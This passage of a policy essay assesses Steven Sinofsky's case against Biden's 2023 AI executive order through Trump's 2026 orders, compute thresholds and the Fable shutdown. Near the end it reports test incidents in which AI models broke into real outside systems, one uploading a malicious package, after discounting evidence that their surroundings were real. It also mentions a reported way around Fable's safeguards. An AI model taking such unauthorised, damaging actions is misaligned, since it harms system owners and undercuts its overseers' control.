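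Ian Betteridge, in a reply that Pixel Envy quotes, compares AI with sciences that governments already restrict, such as nuclear research and chemistry experiments in a garage. He admits that such restrictions stifle innovation but thinks they are entirely justified. If technology executives insist that AI will change the world, he writes, they should get used to "a little stifling too". His comparison supports much stronger regulation than Biden's order, which required only a report for a large AI model, whereas a reactor needs a permit. Sinofsky could reply that physicists were able to calculate what a reactor might do, but nobody could yet measure the danger of an AI model.

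To assess how the order would affect open models, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sorted the AI policies that might affect openness into six categories. They found provisions from five of them in the order. They noted that it did not require licenses. Its reporting threshold was well above anything an open-source project had trained. On balance they thought the order was good news for people who favor openness, though much would depend on how agencies carried it out.

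Narayanan and Kapoor also valued open models, but they came to nearly the opposite conclusion from the a16z letter about the same text, which makes the letter's reading harder to defend. They doubted that anyone could keep capable AI away from criminals, and preferred to strengthen defenses, for example by improving cybersecurity. Mowshowitz also supported stronger defenses, but he did not see how it could end well if bad actors could get the most capable models without restrictions.

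### Who shaped the order

Sinofsky suspects the large technology companies of shaping the order, and they did have access to the White House. Fortune (2023) reports that Biden questioned technology executives at several gatherings while his staff prepared the order. It also reports that he questioned civil society advocates, and that his science advisers and his cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings.

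Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, led the work on the order. He was the White House aide Sinofsky expected only the largest companies to be able to call. Politico's profile of Reed, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, suggests he was unlikely to favor big technology companies. He had co-written an essay calling their chief executives irresponsible and had argued for repealing the law that protects them from lawsuits over what their users post. A mug on his desk carried the names of three antitrust advocates whom critics of Silicon Valley wanted in the administration. In a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2023), campaigners against monopoly welcomed the order and did not treat it as a gift to incumbents, though they too feared that large companies would use AI to entrench themselves.

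The profile also contains the best evidence for Sinofsky's suspicion. In May 2023 the White House called in the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic and told them to come back in a month with ideas for rules. This led the companies to make voluntary commitments in July, including outside testing of their models. Startups could fairly complain that the White House had asked their biggest competitors first.

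The executive order did not require licenses, the rule that would have protected incumbents most, because a license can keep a competitor out of the market altogether. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told Congress that he supported licensing by an independent government body, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also proposed licenses.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper published three months before Biden's order, is the best clue to where the order's threshold of 10^26 operations came from. It gives 10^26 as an example of a threshold above which a model might be dangerous. Its list of dangers also resembles the order's, and includes helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons and evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation". The order uses the same phrase, with "or" instead of "and". No known document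 shows that the drafters took the number or the phrase from this paper, but it is hard to believe that they had never seen it.

The 24 listed authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and think-tank researchers, so Sinofsky was partly right about where such numbers came from. He was probably wrong that the companies picked this one to suit their own plans. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a number that developers could check before training and that would exempt small companies and academics. They estimated that the computing alone for a model of that size would cost about $100 million or more, so any developer that reached the number could afford the paperwork.

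The paper also discusses the weaknesses of a threshold. It makes no definite recommendation, but suggests that a formula could lower the threshold over time as algorithms improve. It also warns of regulatory capture, although people engaged in capture might give the same warning. Sara Hooker, who dismissed compute thresholds a year later, is a listed author, but listed authors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

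RAND appears to have had unusual influence on the order. In his Senate Commerce Committee letter, Ted Cruz wrote that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had given the Senate in September 2023. A RAND spokesperson said the institute had only provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Alstott and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had both joined RAND from the White House. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave RAND about $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk. The foundation also supported many safety advocates.

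Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Documents the Examiner obtained show that Matheny, while at the White House, hired Ben Buchanan from a research center funded by the same foundation. The documents concern staffing and do not show who drafted the order. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

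These connections do not amount to lobbying by incumbents. Cruz cites Tasha McCauley, a RAND researcher who sat on OpenAI's board, as a tie between RAND and the company, but she voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive less than three weeks after Biden signed the order. Brendan Bordelon, the Politico reporter who uncovered RAND's role, told Schreckinger (2023) in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* that even critics think most of these people sincerely fear a catastrophe. Some suspect that the focus on catastrophe still helps AI companies by distracting officials from privacy, bias and copyright. The order is poor evidence of this, since it dealt with privacy and bias at length.

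A16z also had money at stake. It had invested in Replit, whose chief executive signed a16z's letter, and a month later it led a large investment in Mistral, whose chief executive had also signed. Both companies stood to lose from restrictions on open models. A16z was already helping to fund political groups that had raised $78 million to support candidates friendly to cryptocurrency. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* reports that it later contributed to a similar group for AI.

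Bordelon thought the least-funded view was that AI would develop in fits and starts, like any other technology, and that people would muddle through the setbacks. Sinofsky takes a similar view in the essay.

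## How the arguments stand after the order was revoked

Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day back in office, as he had promised during his campaign. On 23 January 2025 he signed a replacement whose goal was American dominance in AI. The reporting duties in section 4.2 lapsed about a year after the Commerce Department sent out its first survey.

Other parts of Biden's program lasted longer. The AI Safety Institute, which his officials had set up inside NIST to test models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. In 2026 Commerce announced that leading developers had agreed to let the center test their models before release, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's policy on the government's own use of AI but still required agencies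 to test high-impact systems and assess their risks. Two months after Trump revoked the order, the National Academies published the study of biological risks that Biden had requested.

Sinofsky compared executive orders to the constant threat of a reorganization at work. The comparison fits what happened to NIST's testers quite well, but it fits the AI companies less well because the revocation only freed them from an obligation.

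### Trump's executive orders

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order intended to limit state regulation of AI. *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that he said AI companies needed a central source of approval. In July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump could not repeal those laws himself, so he told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. Sinofsky had accused Biden of also looking for what he could do without Congress.

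In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. In response, White House staff drafted Trump's next AI order, which dealt with AI and cybersecurity, and invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch him sign it on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning without other officials knowing. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and help China catch up.

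Sinofsky complained that nobody can trace who influenced an executive order. In this case, the public learned of the phone call only because officials talked to reporters. But private influence blocked some regulation here, whereas he had expected it to produce regulation.

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the review works like this:

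1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can fix weaknesses early.

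All of this is voluntary, and under section 3(c) nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing. The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Most of the order concerned the government's own defenses. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break existing laws against hacking, the kind of enforcement Sinofsky recommends.

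Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that Trump could not have required licenses without a statute to support him, and that he cited none. But ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5, for foreigners, wherever they lived. Anthropic shut out all its customers to be sure of complying. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company replied that it had found only minor, already known bugs in its own tests, and that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

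At the government's request, OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Officials approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recounts these events and calls Biden's requirements small in comparison. The center is a liberal think tank critical of Trump, but some on the right agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from a think tank on the technology-minded right, also describes an involuntary licensing regime and says nobody, including the administration, knows its requirements. Even Brad Smith, the Microsoft president who had supported licensing, complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*.

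Officials finished the voluntary framework by 1 August but did not publish it. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) says they previewed it to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to release it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, and that no public criteria determine who can be a trusted partner. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that, despite a September agreement, the administration refused around the start of November to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

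Sinofsky's objections to secrecy and to the advantages of well-connected companies apply to this system much more than to Biden's. He could mock the number 10^26 because Biden had published it, but a startup cannot object to or plan for a rule it has never seen. Still, the known restrictions in June applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the market leaders, so the system has not simply favored incumbents.

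Frazier and Rozenshtein give a reason to doubt that less regulation in 2023 would have led to less in 2026. In late May, they argued that without a settled procedure, the White House would improvise under pressure once a dangerous model appeared, and would probably overreach. The Fable shutdown came 17 days later. Trump had signed his order by then, but the framework did not yet exist, and a voluntary process might not have restrained him anyway.

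Like Sinofsky, they call for Congress to act, as does the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, which warns that executive measures "can be undone as easily as they are made". But they call for more urgency than he does, with Congress settling the rules for advanced models soon.

### What Biden's order cost

Commerce never finalized the reporting rule it proposed in September 2024, so the survey was the only form of the requirement that companies faced. The department had estimated that no more than 15 companies met its thresholds and that reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. Agencies have an incentive to underestimate the burden of their rules, but even ten times as much work would have been a small expense for a company spending $100 million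 on a training run.

The general threshold also had little time to affect anyone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that the first model known to have passed 10^26 operations was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. xAI must have done much of the training while the order was in force, so it presumably had to report, but the requirement does not seem to have slowed the company down.

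The Commerce Department's July 2024 report on open-weight models recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks and, for the time being, not restrict the release of model weights. Sinofsky had expected a flood of proposals to curtail private AI, but the department's work on these models did not produce one. A week before the report, Meta had released the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

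The growth of American AI under the order is poor evidence that the order did no harm. Private investment in American AI companies rose from about $67 billion in 2023 to about $109 billion in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index, but investors were reacting to ChatGPT, and nobody knows how much they would have invested without the order. The damage Sinofsky feared would also be hard to see in such totals, because it would consist of companies never founded and products never attempted. For the same reasons, growth after the order was revoked in January 2025 is poor evidence that the revocation helped.

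The order required little, which is better evidence that it did little harm. This doesn't show how much harm a stricter successor would have done, which worried many of the order's opponents more. The Fable shutdown, which Biden could not have carried out under section 4.2, gives some idea. Anthropic described Fable as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and the government took it off the market without publishing a standard that the company had failed to meet.

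### What became of 10^26

On the day Trump revoked the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had built it on an earlier model, V3, which used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common estimate allows six operations per active parameter for each token:

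6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth of the order's threshold. The further training that turned V3 into R1 added far too little to reach it. Much of R1's ability also came from working through problems at length before answering, and a threshold based on training compute doesn't count the computing a model does when someone uses it.

DeepSeek, however, was still catching up with OpenAI. Developers usually first reach a new level of ability with a very large training run, and others later reproduce it more cheaply. A government can therefore use a compute threshold as a sign that a new ability may be coming, but not to identify which models have that ability a year later.

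After Biden's order was revoked, California and New York put its interim threshold of 10^26 operations into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December. These laws support Sinofsky's warning about hard-coded limits more than anything that happened under the order itself. Biden's commerce secretary could have changed the threshold, but in California a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

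California's legislators tried to protect small companies by reserving the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A startup that benefits from cheaper chips will therefore not face those duties just because it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

| | Biden's order (2023) | California's law (2025) | Trump's June order (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What brings a model under the rules** | More than 10^26 operations, for most models | More than 10^26 operations | A classified test of cyber capabilities |
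| **Who can tell in advance** | The developer | The developer | The NSA |
| **Main consequence** | Confidential reports to Commerce | Published safety information and reports of serious incidents | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |

Trump's test measures something much closer to the danger than training compute, as critics of compute thresholds had asked. But developers can estimate a model's compute before training it, while they cannot know in advance how the finished model will do on a secret test. Publishing the test would help developers, though it might also help them train models to pass it.

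*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will have exceeded 10^26 operations by the end of 2028.

The growth in training compute also bears on Sinofsky's claim that AI lagged behind Moore's law. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, compared with about 1.4-fold under Moore's law. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, tried to measure the models' abilities directly, which Sinofsky had said nobody could do reliably. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and used those times to estimate how long a task each model could complete with a 50% success rate. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is about elevenfold in two years, compared with twofold under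 Moore's law. The result may not apply to other kinds of work, but on the best measure available Sinofsky was wrong about the pace of AI progress.

### The problems that arrived

In 2023 Sinofsky saw "no in-market problems" that could justify regulation. Biden's order had listed automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities among the dangers of AI, and two and a half years later Mythos made that danger concrete. Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable*, an article sympathetic to safety advocates, argues that opponents of regulation had assumed models would never become this powerful, and that their position collapsed because of Mythos.

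This is too hard on Sinofsky. He argued that government should regulate problems it knows about, and in June 2026 Trump was responding to a capability that Anthropic had already demonstrated. Sinofsky did not predict that AI would stay weak. Trump's order also fits his advice better than Biden's long list does, because it limits the review to cyber risks and makes participation voluntary. Mythos is stronger evidence against Sinofsky's claim that "inferior" models and the internet could already do everything on Biden's list. If they could, a president so hostile to regulation probably would not have signed an order in response to a new model.

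Biden's reporting duty also might not have made much difference. If it had still been in force, Anthropic would have had to share its test results on software vulnerabilities, but the company voluntarily announced what Mythos could do. The duty would have mattered more with a developer that preferred not to disclose its model's capabilities.

Sinofsky could point out that the danger may be temporary. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, predicts that tools like Mythos will favor defenders in the long run, because defenders can find and repair flaws first. But it calls the period before those repairs a "legitimate risk" that deserves proportionate measures. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, had opposed Biden's order.

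Later incidents are harder to fit into Sinofsky's scheme. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic (2026) explains in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

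All of this happened during testing, not to a customer using a product. A government that waits for problems in the market would miss such harm unless the developer chose to disclose it, as Anthropic did. Existing law may not help much. The main federal hacking statute generally requires someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and the people involved thought they were running a contained test. The owner of a damaged system could still sue for negligence.

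Sinofsky's forecast that AI would reorganize work more than destroy it has held up fairly well so far. But *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed American jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In Canada, Statistics Canada (2026) found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

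### Sinofsky in 2026

Sinofsky is more certain of AI's importance than he was in 2023. In *Death of Software. Nah* (Sinofsky, 2026), from February, he writes of a transition to the "next wave, generation, platform of computing". He compares it with the moves to the graphical PC, online shopping and streaming, and thinks people are wrong to expect the change all at once. He also writes that the transition might look like earlier ones "but really isn't". That remark is about business, not safety, but it fits poorly with his 2023 case against the order, which relied on AI resembling the microprocessor and the database.

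Sinofsky has not changed his mind about regulation. In the interview *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet*, which a16z posted on 27 July 2026, he and colleagues discuss the precautionary principle, open-source models and the possibility that existing laws already cover many of the risks. All three subjects appear in his writing from 2023. They discuss competition with China more prominently than he did in the essay on the order, where he warned only that new companies in unnamed "other countries" might benefit. a16z's summary mentions neither Biden's order nor Trump's, although the government had forced Fable off the market the month before.

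The "yet" in the title leaves room for new rules later. But the PC had been around for about 20 years when Microsoft began the security campaign that Sinofsky considers well timed. ChatGPT was less than four years old in July 2026, so a similar timetable would put new rules many years away.
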